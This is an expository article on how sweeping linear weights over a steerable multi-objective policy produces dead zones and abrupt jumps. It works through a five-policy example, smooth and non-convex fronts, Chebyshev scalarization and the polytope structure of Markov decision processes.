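# Jumps and Dead Zones When Sweeping Linear Weights over a Steerable Policy

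## Weights, trade-offs and steerable policies

A steerable policy is a decision-making system whose behavior users can change at the time of use by setting weights on several objectives. For example, someone who wants a writing assistant to be both thorough and brief puts more weight on one quality than the other, and the system chooses the behavior with the best weighted total. As the weights change steadily, the behavior often stays the same over long ranges and then switches to a very different one after a small further change.

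Practical decisions usually involve conflicting aims. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) gives the example of choosing how to travel from one country to another. The trip should be fast, cheap and convenient, but it is seldom all three. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a lake whose operators store water in winter and spring for the irrigation season, which raises the risk of a flood. Neither problem has a best answer until someone decides how much of one aim is worth giving up for another, and weights are the simplest way to write that decision down.

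### Scores and the front

A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Hayes and colleagues define it as a function that gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. A robot's controller is a policy. A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one).

An *objective* is one quality that somebody wants from the policy, together with a way of putting a number on it. A policy's *score vector* is the list of its scores, one per objective. For tasks that unfold over many steps, Hayes and colleagues compute it as

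V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where each r is the list of rewards received at one step, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that chance can affect. A language model usually earns its rewards only when an answer is complete, and its score vector is then the average rating of its answers over many prompts.

Five imaginary policies for a question-answering assistant illustrate most of what follows. Each has scores out of 10 for thoroughness (x) and brevity (y).

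| Policy | Thoroughness x | Brevity y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the five dominates any other, because thoroughness rises and brevity falls at every step down the table. B would dominate a sixth policy with scores (3, 7), so nobody who cares about these two qualities would have a reason to choose that policy. The *front*, or Pareto front, is the set of achievable score vectors that no other achievable score vector dominates. Along it, no objective can rise without another falling. All five policies are on the front, including A, which has a thoroughness of zero, so being on the front does not show that a policy does well on every objective.

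### Weighted sums and supported points

The front narrows the choice without making it. To pick one policy, a steerable system computes a *weighted sum*, which the literature also calls linear scalarization. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on thoroughness, and the rest on brevity, the weighted sum of a policy is

S = w·x + (1 − w)·y

and the system returns the policy for which S is largest. With more objectives there are more weights, none of them negative, and together they add up to 1. At w = 0.5 the sums are 6 for B, 5.5 for D and for E, and 5 for A and for C, so the user gets B.

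A weight of this kind is an exchange rate between units, not a share of the result. If the assistant's makers had marked brevity out of 30 instead of 10, tripling every brevity score, the same setting of w = 0.5 would select A, even though no policy or preference had changed. A larger weight also does not necessarily produce a proportionate gain. Hayes and colleagues describe an engineer who wants to double a power system's average output and finds that doubling the reward for output does not do it, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026) uses one symbol for the trade-off a user requests and another for the weight that controls training, and notes that the two need not coincide.

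A point of the front is *supported* if there is at least one setting of the weights at which no other policy has a larger weighted sum. The five policies differ here, although they are all on the front:

- A, B and C are supported, and each is the sole best policy over a whole range of weights. Such points are *corners*.
- D is supported too, but only just. At a single setting between 0.5 and 0.6 it ties with B and C, and at every other setting some policy beats it.
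- E is unsupported. It trails B by 0.5 at w = 0.5 and C by 0.4 at w = 0.6, and no setting in between closes the gap.

*Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) draws the same distinctions, using the terms supported extreme, supported nonextreme and unsupported. In combinatorial problems, where a solution is a selection from many discrete parts, the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with problem size, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025). A weighted sum cannot reach any of these points.

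Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, warns that the literature contains several conflicting definitions of a supported point. Some allow only weights above zero, because at w = 0 thoroughness counts for nothing. A policy with scores (2, 10) would then tie with A, and the system could choose A even though the other policy dominates it. The disagreement doesn't matter here, because *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) reports that the definitions coincide for combinatorial problems with two objectives. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy by trial and reward, a *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that includes a best one for every setting of the weights. A, B and C form such a set, so a user who judges by weighted sums alone loses nothing if D and E are removed.

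### How a policy becomes steerable

In research on language models, "steering" can mean conditioning a model on a stated preference or editing its internal activations while it runs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses only the first sense, which is the one that matters for weights. The goal is for the model's behavior to vary systematically with the preferences its user specifies, which *One Model for All* (2026) calls controllability. There are four main ways to achieve it.

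The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each setting of the weights, with the weighted sum as its reward, and give the user the one that matches. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) treat this as the standard baseline but object that it requires training too many models. The grid of settings must be fine because, as they quote from earlier work, "minor [preference] variations may result in significant changes in the solution".

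A developer can instead train one model that takes the weights as an input. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) fed the weights to a game-playing network along with the image of the game. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) wrote them into a small set of added parameters in each layer of a language model. Lee and colleagues put them in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

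Rame and colleagues train one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and then merge the models by averaging their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. This gives a single new model without further training.

The last method leaves the single-objective models as they are and mixes their output probabilities. In the version from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the system raises each model's probability for a candidate token to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the largest product.

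For two objectives and eleven settings, these methods require eleven, one, two and two trained models, respectively. The methods can overlap. For example, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) gives each objective its own adapter, a small add-on to a frozen model. It mixes the adapters by weight, as in merging, but trains them together under many different mixtures.

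The other methods take less compute than the first, but only the first optimizes the weighted sum at every setting it offers, and even there training may fall short of the optimum. Merging and mixing use a combination rule to produce intermediate trade-offs, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, no training run has optimized. Shi and colleagues prove that under common training penalties, the best policy for an intermediate setting may not be among the merged models. A single model that takes weights as input can also have weak regions. When Lee and colleagues concentrated training on balanced weights, the model traded harmlessness against helpfulness well, but its front for humor against helpfulness collapsed. Karouzos and Aletras rescale each reward within every batch of sampled answers, and they acknowledge that their training therefore need not maximize any fixed weighted sum of the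 raw scores. So when a real system responds unevenly to a sweep, the cause may be the weighted sum itself or the method that approximates it. The five policies avoid this ambiguity because the best one can be computed exactly.

### A first sweep

A *sweep* sets the weights to a series of values and records which behavior the system selects at each. Eleven settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, are a common choice, and both Shi et al. and Karouzos and Aletras use them on language models. The table gives each policy's weighted sum at every setting.

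| w | A | B | C | D | E | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 5.1 | A |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | A |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | A |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | B |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 | C |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.7 | C |
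| 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | C |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 | C |
| 1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | C |

Across the eleven settings, the system selects A four times, B twice and C five times. It never selects D or E, although D, which scores 7 for thoroughness and 4 for brevity, is a compromise that a user might well want.

A *dead zone* is a range of weights over which the selected behavior does not change. The sweep shows one from 0 to 0.3, a short one from 0.4 to 0.5, and one from 0.6 to 1. The true edges lie between grid points, where two policies have equal weighted sums. A *jump* is a large change in behavior caused by a small change in weight. Between 0.5 and 0.6, thoroughness rises from 4 to 10 and brevity falls from 8 to 0, so one tenth of the weight range covers most of the range of both objectives. The change between 0.3 and 0.4 is smaller, from (0, 10) to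 (4, 8).

Engineers have often met this pattern, and the textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* lists it as a drawback of the weighted sum. The chapter notes that evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points along the front, and that it is not apparent which weights would space them evenly. The unevenness also wastes money for anyone who trains a separate model at each setting, since eleven training runs on the five policies would produce only three distinct models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same hazard for language models, where the effect of changing the weights is hard to predict and casual exploration can turn up redundant policies while missing valuable ones.

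They also imagine a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and finds that the model does not behave as intended. The five policies provide a severe example of this problem. At w = 0.75, the system selects C, which has no brevity, even though a quarter of the weight is on brevity. When the user lowers w to 0.65, the system still selects C.

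Someone who turns the dial from 0.9 to 0.6 and sees no change might decide that the dial is broken, or that brevity has no influence on the system. Turning it further to 0.5 would refute both ideas, but might lead them to conclude, wrongly, that nothing exists between the long answers of C and the short ones of B. Hayes and colleagues call the usual practice of adjusting a reward, watching the result and adjusting again "a semi-blind manual process". Dead zones make this process harder because most adjustments give no information about where the next change lies.

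Dead zones also limit what an observer can infer about a user's weights. Kim and colleagues point to research on personalized language models that estimates each user's weights from the answers the user prefers. Suppose a user settles on C, with the dial at 0.8. Any setting from 0.6 to 1 would have produced the same answers, so the user's satisfaction with them is no evidence for 0.8 over 0.65. Settling on B reveals more about the user's weights, because B appears over a much shorter range of settings. A user who would have preferred D can't get it at any setting and will most likely settle on B or C. An observer who sees only the final setting can't distinguish that user from one who wanted the answer they got.

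## Why many weights select one behavior and one weight can select many

A sweep in steps of 0.1 locates the edge of a dead zone only to within 0.1. Given the scores, one can compute the exact settings at which the selected behavior changes. The same algebra shows why D is best at only one setting and E is never best.

### Switching weights

Suppose that moving from one policy on the front to another gains Δx in thoroughness and loses Δy in brevity. At weight w, the move adds w·Δx to the weighted sum and subtracts (1 − w)·Δy. The two policies tie when these amounts are equal, which happens at

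w* = Δy / (Δx + Δy)

The briefer policy has the larger sum below w*, and the more thorough one has the larger sum above it. From A to B, thoroughness rises by 4 and brevity falls by 2, so w* = 2/6 = 1/3. From B to C, thoroughness rises by 6 and brevity falls by 8, so w* = 8/14 = 4/7, or about 0.571. These are the example's two *switching weights*. A is best from 0 to 1/3, B from 1/3 to 4/7, and C from 4/7 to 1.

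The formula gives the weight w* at which any two policies tie, but the system switches there only if no other policy scores higher. For instance, A and C tie at 1/2 with 5 points each, but B has 6. To find the actual switches, we start at A and compute w* against each of the other policies, which gives 1/3 for B, 5/11 for E, 6/13 for D and 1/2 for C. As w rises from 0, B is the first to tie with A, so the first switch is at 1/3. Repeating the calculation from B gives 3/5 for E and 4/7 for both D and C.

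Because D lies exactly halfway between B and C, its weighted sum exceeds B's by 7w − 4 and C's by the opposite amount, 4 − 7w. Unless w = 4/7, one of these differences is negative, so either B or C has a higher sum than D. At w = 4/7, B, C and D all have a sum of 40/7, and this is the only weight at which D is among the best.

E's sum exceeds B's by 5w − 3, which is positive only above 3/5, and exceeds C's by 5 − 9w, which is positive only below 5/9. Since 3/5 is larger than 5/9, no weight puts E ahead of both. E comes closest at 4/7, where its sum is 39/7, 1/7 less than B's and C's. A one-point gain in E's brevity score, from 5 to 6, would make it the best policy from 0.5 to 0.6, and D would lose its tie.

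A weight of w means that the user will give up at most w/(1 − w) points of brevity for one more point of thoroughness. Moving from A to B loses 1/2 point of brevity per point of thoroughness gained, and moving from B to C loses 4/3, so B is best for every user whose limit lies between 1/2 and 4/3. Moving from B to E loses 3/2 per point, but moving from E to C loses only 5/4. Any user willing to move from B to E would therefore also gain by continuing to C, so no weight selects E.

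The two weights at which the selected behavior changes depend on the units of the scores, so multiplying every thoroughness score by 10 moves them to about 0.05 and 0.12.

### Corners and flat segments

On a plot with thoroughness on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). The best policy is at the last achievable point the line touches as it slides up and to the right. Emmerich and Deutz likewise describe the solutions of a weighted sum as the points where such a line touches the front.

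The weight sets the tilt of the line, which is horizontal at w = 0 and vertical at w = 1. As the weight changes, the line rolls around the outside of the front. At a corner such as B, it can pivot through a range of tilts while touching only B. When its slope matches that of the straight segment from B to C, it touches B, D and C at once, and the slightest further tilt leaves it touching only C.

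So a corner is best for a range of weights, while a point inside a flat segment is best for only one. A behavior's *weight cell* is the set of weights for which it is best. With two objectives and one dial, a corner's cell is an interval between two switching weights, or between a switching weight and the end of the dial. A's cell covers 33% of the dial, B's 24% and C's 43%. D's cell is the single weight 4/7, and E's is empty.

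These widths are unrelated to distances on the front. Nearly a quarter of the dial corresponds to the single point B, but only one weight corresponds to the whole 10-unit segment from B to C. A user who turns the dial at a steady rate therefore spends all of the time at corners.

At exactly 4/7, the weights do not determine the behavior. Three policies tie, and which one the system returns depends on its tie-breaking rule or on a rounding error. Any mixture of B and C ties as well. For example, an assistant that answers half of its prompts like B and half like C has average scores of (7, 4), the same as D. One weight can therefore select infinitely many behaviors, with thoroughness scores ranging from 4 to 10.

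### The best weighted score as a function of the weight

The same facts can be drawn a second way, with w on the horizontal axis and the weighted sum on the vertical axis. Each policy is then a straight line, because its weighted sum is y + w(x − y). The line runs from the policy's brevity at w = 0 to its thoroughness at w = 1.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Slope (x − y) | Where the line is highest |
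|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 10w | −10 | 0 to 1/3 |
| B | 8 − 4w | −4 | 1/3 to 4/7 |
| E | 5 + w | 1 | nowhere |
| D | 4 + 3w | 3 | 4/7 only, in a tie |
| C | 10w | 10 | 4/7 to 1 |

The best weighted score, u(w), is the height of the highest line at each w. It falls from 10 to about 6.67 at w = 1/3, falls more gently to about 5.71 at w = 4/7, and climbs back to 10. A curve that follows the highest of several straight lines is always *convex*, which means its slope never decreases from left to right.

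Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) prove this for any number of objectives in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*. They minimize costs, whereas the example maximizes scores, so their curve is concave instead of convex. They also show that the slopes of the curve are the objective values of the selected solution. In the example, the slope at any w is the selected policy's thoroughness minus its brevity. Extending a straight piece of the curve to both edges of the drawing gives the policy's brevity at the left edge and its thoroughness at the right.

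A straight piece of u(w) is therefore a dead zone, and a kink is a jump. The slope increases at a kink by Δx + Δy, the total change in the two scores, so this increase measures the size of the jump. The increase is 6 at w = 1/3 and 14 at w = 4/7. Many lines can touch the curve at a kink without rising above it. At w = 4/7, these lines have slopes from −4 to 10 and belong to B, C, D and the mixtures of B and C. A corner of the front thus corresponds to a straight piece of u(w), and a flat segment of the front corresponds to a kink.

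Because u(w) is convex, its slope cannot decrease. Raising the weight on thoroughness can therefore leave an exactly optimal system's thoroughness unchanged or make it jump up, but cannot reduce it. If a real system's measured thoroughness falls as the weight rises, the cause is probably noisy scores, incomplete training or a method that does not maximize the weighted sum.

### Smooth fronts

Corners and gaps are unavoidable with only a handful of policies. Suppose instead that developers could produce a policy for every point on a quarter circle of radius 10 centered at the origin, from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The touching line meets the circle in the direction (w, 1 − w), so the selected scores are 10(w, 1 − w)/√(w² + (1 − w)²). These scores change continuously with w, with no dead zones or jumps.

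Continuous movement need not be even movement. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, asked why evenly spread weights give unevenly spread points even when the front has a favorable shape. They traced the effect to the slope of the front. On a smooth front, the touching line is a tangent, so if the front loses s points of brevity per point of thoroughness at some place, the weight that selects that place is

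w = s / (1 + s)

The weight therefore fixes the slope, and the system goes wherever the front has that slope. Many weights correspond to a short stretch of the front where the slope changes quickly, while a few weights cover a long stretch where it hardly changes. Das and Dennis conclude that evenly spaced points often correspond to very unevenly spaced weights. They illustrate this by assuming several front shapes and calculating the weights that would space the points evenly.

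The quarter circle is a mild case. To go from (0, 10) to its midpoint in five equal steps, the dial has to stop at about 0.14, 0.25, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.5. A nearly flat front is far more demanding. Consider the curve

y = 10 − x + 0.02x(10 − x)

which has the same end points, (0, 10) and (10, 0), and bulges only half a point above the straight line between them. Its steepness s grows from 0.8 at the brief end to 1.2 at the thorough end. All the weights that select anything between the two ends therefore lie between 0.8/1.8 and 1.2/2.2, or from about 0.44 to 0.55. The table shows the thoroughness that the system selects on each front in the usual eleven-step sweep.

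| w | Five policies | Quarter circle | Nearly flat front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every level of thoroughness from 0 to 10 has a policy on the nearly flat front and a weight that selects it, but the sweep finds only one policy between the two ends. At these eleven settings, the nearly flat front appears to respond more abruptly than the five policies do. A finer sweep shows the difference between the two cases. On the nearly flat front, each 0.01 increase in the weight from 0.44 to 0.55 raises thoroughness by about 1 point. With the five policies, finer steps produce nothing new between B and C, except at a weight of exactly 4/7.

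Curvature puts a number on this. The distance that the selected point moves along a smooth front, per unit of weight, is

R / (w² + (1 − w)²)

where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the front at that point. The denominator always lies between 1/2 and 1, so the speed lies between R and 2R, and the shape of the front matters far more than the position of the dial. R is 10 everywhere on the quarter circle and about 71 in the middle of the nearly flat front. A corner is the extreme case in which R is zero and the selected point does not move. A flat segment is the opposite extreme, with an infinite R and a jump.

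The formula covers only weights that correspond to some slope of the front, and the long dead zones at both ends of the nearly flat front lie outside that range. At (0, 10), the first bit of extra thoroughness already reduces brevity by 0.8 points per point gained, which is too much for any user with a weight below 0.44. On the quarter circle, the front starts out level, so the first bit of thoroughness reduces brevity by almost nothing, and any positive weight is enough to leave the end point. At the other end the circle is vertical, so any weight below 1 is enough to leave that end point. In general, if the front's steepness is s₀ at the brief end and s₁ at the thorough end, there is one dead zone from 0 to s₀/(1 + s₀) and another from s₁/(1 + s₁) to 1. Both disappear only if s₀ is zero and s₁ is infinite.

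Emmerich and Deutz call a point *properly efficient* if its trade-offs are bounded, which with two objectives means that the front has a finite, nonzero slope there. The end points of the nearly flat front are properly efficient, and each is selected over more than two fifths of the dial. Those of the quarter circle are not, and a weighted sum reaches them only when one objective has zero weight.

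### Fronts that curve inward

All this assumes that the front bulges outward, toward better scores. Researchers call such a front convex, a term that matches the front's shape when the objectives are costs. Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, state the standard theorem that in a convex problem every point of the front is a solution for some set of weights. They add that weighted sums may work poorly on non-convex problems, such as the traveling salesman problem. Das and Dennis argue geometrically that weighted sums reach all parts of a front only if it is convex.

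Emmerich and Deutz work through a case with a smooth front that curves the wrong way for a weighted sum. The goal is to enclose a rectangular field with as large an area and as little fencing as possible. For any length of fence the best shape is a square, so the front consists of squares of every size. With equal weights, the square with sides of 2 satisfies the tangent condition. But a square with sides of a has a weighted sum of a²/2 − 2a, which is lowest at a = 2, so the square that satisfies the condition is the worst one. The weighted sum has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the field grows.

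Limiting the sides to 10 gives the problem an answer, but not a very useful one. If w is the weight on area, the best choice is no field when w is below 2/7 and the full 10 by 10 field when w is above it. Every square in between is on the front, but no weight selects it, so the best choice jumps from one end of the front to the other. E is also on the front but never selected, because it lies in a smaller dent between B and C.

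Other ways of combining the scores can reach such points. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, compares weighted sums with three alternatives, and notes that the choice among them influences which compromise an engineer ends up with and whether the unsupported parts of the front are within reach. A common alternative is the *Chebyshev* rule, which measures how far each score falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and selects the policy whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. With (10, 10) as the ideal, this rule selects all five policies in turn:

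- A up to w = 1/6
- B from 1/6 to 5/11
- E from 5/11 to 3/5
- D from 3/5 to 10/13
- C above 10/13

The jumps are smaller, but the dead zones remain because the whole range of weights still maps to only five policies. Smooth fronts can also have dead zones at the ends of the weight range under this rule. Kaya, Noakes and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-objective Variational Curves*, used it to plan paths on a sphere that trade off low speed against low acceleration. Every weight from 0 to 0.9059 gave the same path. They call the rest of the range the "essential interval" and recommend computing it in advance, because weights outside it only give an end point of the front again.

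In a later paper, Das and Dennis dropped weights and developed a method in which evenly spaced parameters produce evenly spaced points on the front, whatever the relative scales of the objectives. The parameters are positions rather than exchange rates, so a user of such a dial would choose a position on the front instead of stating how much a point of thoroughness is worth.

### Three objectives

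With three objectives, the three weights add up to 1, so every possible setting is a point in a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one objective. Two policies tie along a straight line because a tie is a single linear equation in the weights. A policy's weight cell is the area on its side of every line where it ties with another policy, so the cell is a convex polygon.

Suppose that the assistant's makers also score friendliness, with A and C getting 8 and B getting 5, and leave D and E aside for now. B's cell is now a small triangle. One side lies on the edge where friendliness has no weight, between the two earlier switch points at 1/3 and 4/7. The cell narrows to a point at weights of 3/8 for thoroughness, 3/8 for brevity and 1/4 for friendliness, so no setting with a higher friendliness weight selects B. B's share falls from 24% of the dial to 6% of the triangle of possible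 weights. On a grid with steps of 0.1, four of the 66 settings select B.

A user can run into trouble here even while keeping the weights on thoroughness and brevity equal. If the friendliness weight starts at zero and rises, the system selects B until that weight reaches 1/4. From then on, A and C tie, and even a tiny difference between the other two weights determines whether the answers have a thoroughness of 0 or 10.

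A new objective can also give a cell to a policy that had none. If D scored 9 for friendliness, it would be the best policy in a whole region next to the point where it used to tie with B and C. So whether a policy is a corner depends partly on which qualities the developers measure.

The same pattern holds with three objectives, where the front can have flat faces as well as straight edges. A corner of the front corresponds to a polygon of weights, a straight edge between two corners to a line of weights, and a flat face to a single set of weights.

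Operations researchers have studied these maps for decades under the name weight space decomposition. In *Computing Tchebychev weight space decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization problems*, Perini, Helfrich and colleagues trace the idea to Yu and Zeleny in 1975 and credit Przybylski and colleagues with the first geometric analysis for problems with discrete choices, in 2010. Przybylski and colleagues showed that the cells are convex, that adjacency between cells is mutual, and that the cells of the corners alone cover the entire triangle. The last result generalizes the five-policy example on a line, where A, B and C fill the dial and leave nothing for D and E.

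In an example with three objectives and 25 variables, Perini and colleagues found 69 points on the front. Only 20 had a cell under the weighted sum, so no setting of the weights would show a user the other 49. Under the Chebyshev rule, all 69 points had cells, but the cells can have dents and overlap, which makes the map harder to read.

Perini and colleagues suggest using such maps to judge how sensitive a choice is to the weights. If a solution has a small cell, a slight change in the weights makes another solution better, and they expect some decision makers will want to avoid such a solution. The advice is sensible for someone who is unsure of the weights but sure of the units, because cell size also depends on the units. In the two-objective example, multiplying thoroughness by 10 enlarges C's cell from 43% to 88% of the dial without making C a better compromise.

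### What a jump costs

The best weighted score u(w) does not jump at a switching weight, even if the selected policy changes completely. When the dial moves from w to w′, the policy that was best at w is still available, and its weighted sum changes by |x − y|·|w′ − w|. In the example |x − y| is never more than 10, so u(w′) is at least u(w) − 10·|w′ − w|. The same argument with w and w′ exchanged shows that u(w′) is at most u(w) + 10·|w′ − w|, so a small move of the dial changes the best score only slightly.

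Botros and colleagues prove continuity for any number of objectives, assuming an exact solver and bounded objective values. They note that the proof does not require a unique best solution or continuous objectives.

They measure the cost of a wrong choice as *regret*. When a system uses a behavior chosen for one set of weights to serve a user with another, the regret is the weighted score that this user loses compared with the best behavior for their own weights. It is zero when both sets of weights lie in the same cell, and it is never negative. For two neighboring corners, the difference between the weighted sums is

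(Δx + Δy) · |w − w*|

Near the larger jump, a user who gets the wrong one of B and C loses 14·|w − 4/7| points. With a true weight of 0.56, a user who gets C loses 0.16 points out of a possible 5.76. At 0.5, the loss is 1 point. Botros and colleagues also prove that the regret of a fixed behavior is a convex function of the user's weights, so it grows at a constant or increasing rate as the weight moves away from the behavior's cell. C's regret is about 3.3 points at w = 1/3 and 10 points at w = 0.

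Developers can also use regret to find missing policies. Suppose a developer has solved the problem only at the two ends of the dial and found A and C. Their lines cross at w = 1/2, and Botros and colleagues show that the greatest possible regret between two solved weights is at such a crossing. Solving there reveals B, which is 1 point better. B's line crosses A's at 1/3 and C's at 4/7, and solving at those two weights reveals no improvement, so the map is complete. These five exact solutions locate both switches precisely, whereas the eleven evenly spaced ones left each uncertain by a tenth. Perini and colleagues describe dichotomic search, a long-established version of this procedure for two objectives, as an application of the same idea. With noisy scores the result would be less certain, since differences as small as E's shortfall of 1/7 are easy to miss.

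A jump, then, does almost no harm to a user whose satisfaction really is the weighted sum. At 4/7, this user is equally satisfied with B, C, and D, however different the answers look. For the same reason, a slightly inaccurate dial reduces this user's satisfaction only slightly.

Few people are likely to value answers in exactly this way. A user might instead judge an assistant by the lower of its two scores. Emmerich and Deutz include a term of this kind, which they call "minority interest", in one of their utility functions. By this standard A and C are worth 0, B and D are worth 4, and E is worth 5. This user prefers E, the only policy that no weight selects. The best available settings are in B's cell, and turning the dial slightly past 4/7 lowers the value to this user from 4 to 0. A developer who measured regret by the weighted sum at that point would find almost none, because the sums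 for B and C are nearly equal there.

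## Corners in decision problems, and what smooths them

The front of the five policies has corners because there are only five of them. A real system can take each action with any probability from 0 to 1, so it chooses among infinitely many policies. In a large class of problems, its front still has corners, unlike the smooth quarter circle.

### Why finite problems have corners

Researchers usually model a task with many steps as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. With several objectives, each reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a *randomized* policy can choose among several actions there with fixed probabilities.

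*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, two actions and two objectives. In state 0, action a earns (1, 5) and action b earns (5, 1). In state 1, action a earns (10, 1) and action b earns (5, 2). The next state is equally likely to be either one, whichever action is taken, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. If visits are discounted like rewards, a policy that starts in state 0 makes 1.5 visits to state 0 and 0.5 to state 1, so its scores are 1.5 times its average reward in state 0 plus 0.5 times its average reward in state 1. The table shows the four deterministic policies, with w as the weight on the first score.

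| Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | First score | Second score | Where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 4 | 8.5 | 0 to 1/6 |
| a | a | 6.5 | 8 | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| b | a | 12.5 | 2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| b | b | 10 | 2.5 | nowhere |

Randomized policies can achieve exactly the outcomes in the parallelogram whose corners are these four points. The front consists of the parallelogram's two upper right edges, which are straight and join three of the corners.

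The policy in the last row resembles E. None of the other three deterministic policies dominates it, but a random mix of the policies in the second and third rows scores (10, 4.5), which does dominate it. Similarly, an assistant that answers two thirds of its prompts like B and one third like C averages (6, 5.33), which dominates E, so E is on the front only if the system cannot mix policies.

The same reasoning works for any finite number of states and actions. Each of a policy's scores is a sum, over all states and actions, of discounted visits times reward. The visit counts cannot be negative, and they satisfy one linear equation per state, because the visits to a state must equal the starts plus the arrivals there. A bounded set defined by finitely many linear conditions is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners, such as a polygon or a cube. Multiplying by fixed rewards and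 adding turns this polytope of visit counts into a polytope of scores.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the achievable score vectors form such a polytope and that deterministic policies achieve all its corners. They assume discounted rewards and a nonzero chance of starting in every state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same result for tasks scored by long-run average reward. Their main condition is that each policy eventually settles into a single group of states, wherever it starts.

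Lu and colleagues prove that the achievable scores of such policies form a convex shape, so every point on the front is best for some setting of the weights. They report that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the shape was irregular and that weighted sums therefore miss part of the front. Convexity rules out unsupported points like E, but it does not make the front easy to sweep. A weighted sum of several rewards is itself a single reward, and a process with a single reward always has a deterministic best policy, so almost every weight selects a corner. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the matching result that the best weighted score is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, like u(w) in the five-policy example.

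### How neighboring corners differ

In the two-state problem, neighboring corners differ by one action in one state. Raising w past 1/6 changes the action in state 1, and raising it past 1/2 changes the action in state 0. Li and colleagues prove that the corners joined by any edge of the polytope "almost surely" differ by one action in one state, meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible rewards and transition probabilities.

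Their proof relies on edges being straight. The policies along an edge are mixtures of the two policies at its ends. If those two policies differ in only one state, gradually changing the probabilities in that state moves the scores along a straight line. If they differ in several states, the path almost always curves, so it cannot be an edge.

Exceptions occur only by coincidence, such as when the actions in two states switch at exactly the same weight. Such coincidences are extremely rare for random rewards, but may be less rare when a person writes rewards as round numbers. Luo and Pappas prove their version of the rule for the polytope of visit frequencies, and they state it without the words "almost surely".

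Li and colleagues use the rule to find the whole front without a sweep. Their algorithm solves the problem for one setting of the weights, which gives a policy at one corner. It then evaluates every policy that differs from that one in a single state, keeps those that lie on the front, and repeats from each of them. In small tests with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives, it recovered every face of the front. A sweep over evenly spaced weights could have missed any corner whose weight cell fell between grid points.

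Changing a policy in one state can move its scores a long way. In the two-state problem, the change in state 0 adds 6 points to the first score, which varies by 8.5 points across the front, and takes 6 from the second, which varies by 6.5. Lu and colleagues show that when a policy changes in one state, its scores from every other starting state move in the same direction, scaled down according to how long the policy takes to reach the changed state. Changes to decisions that come early or often therefore move the scores most.

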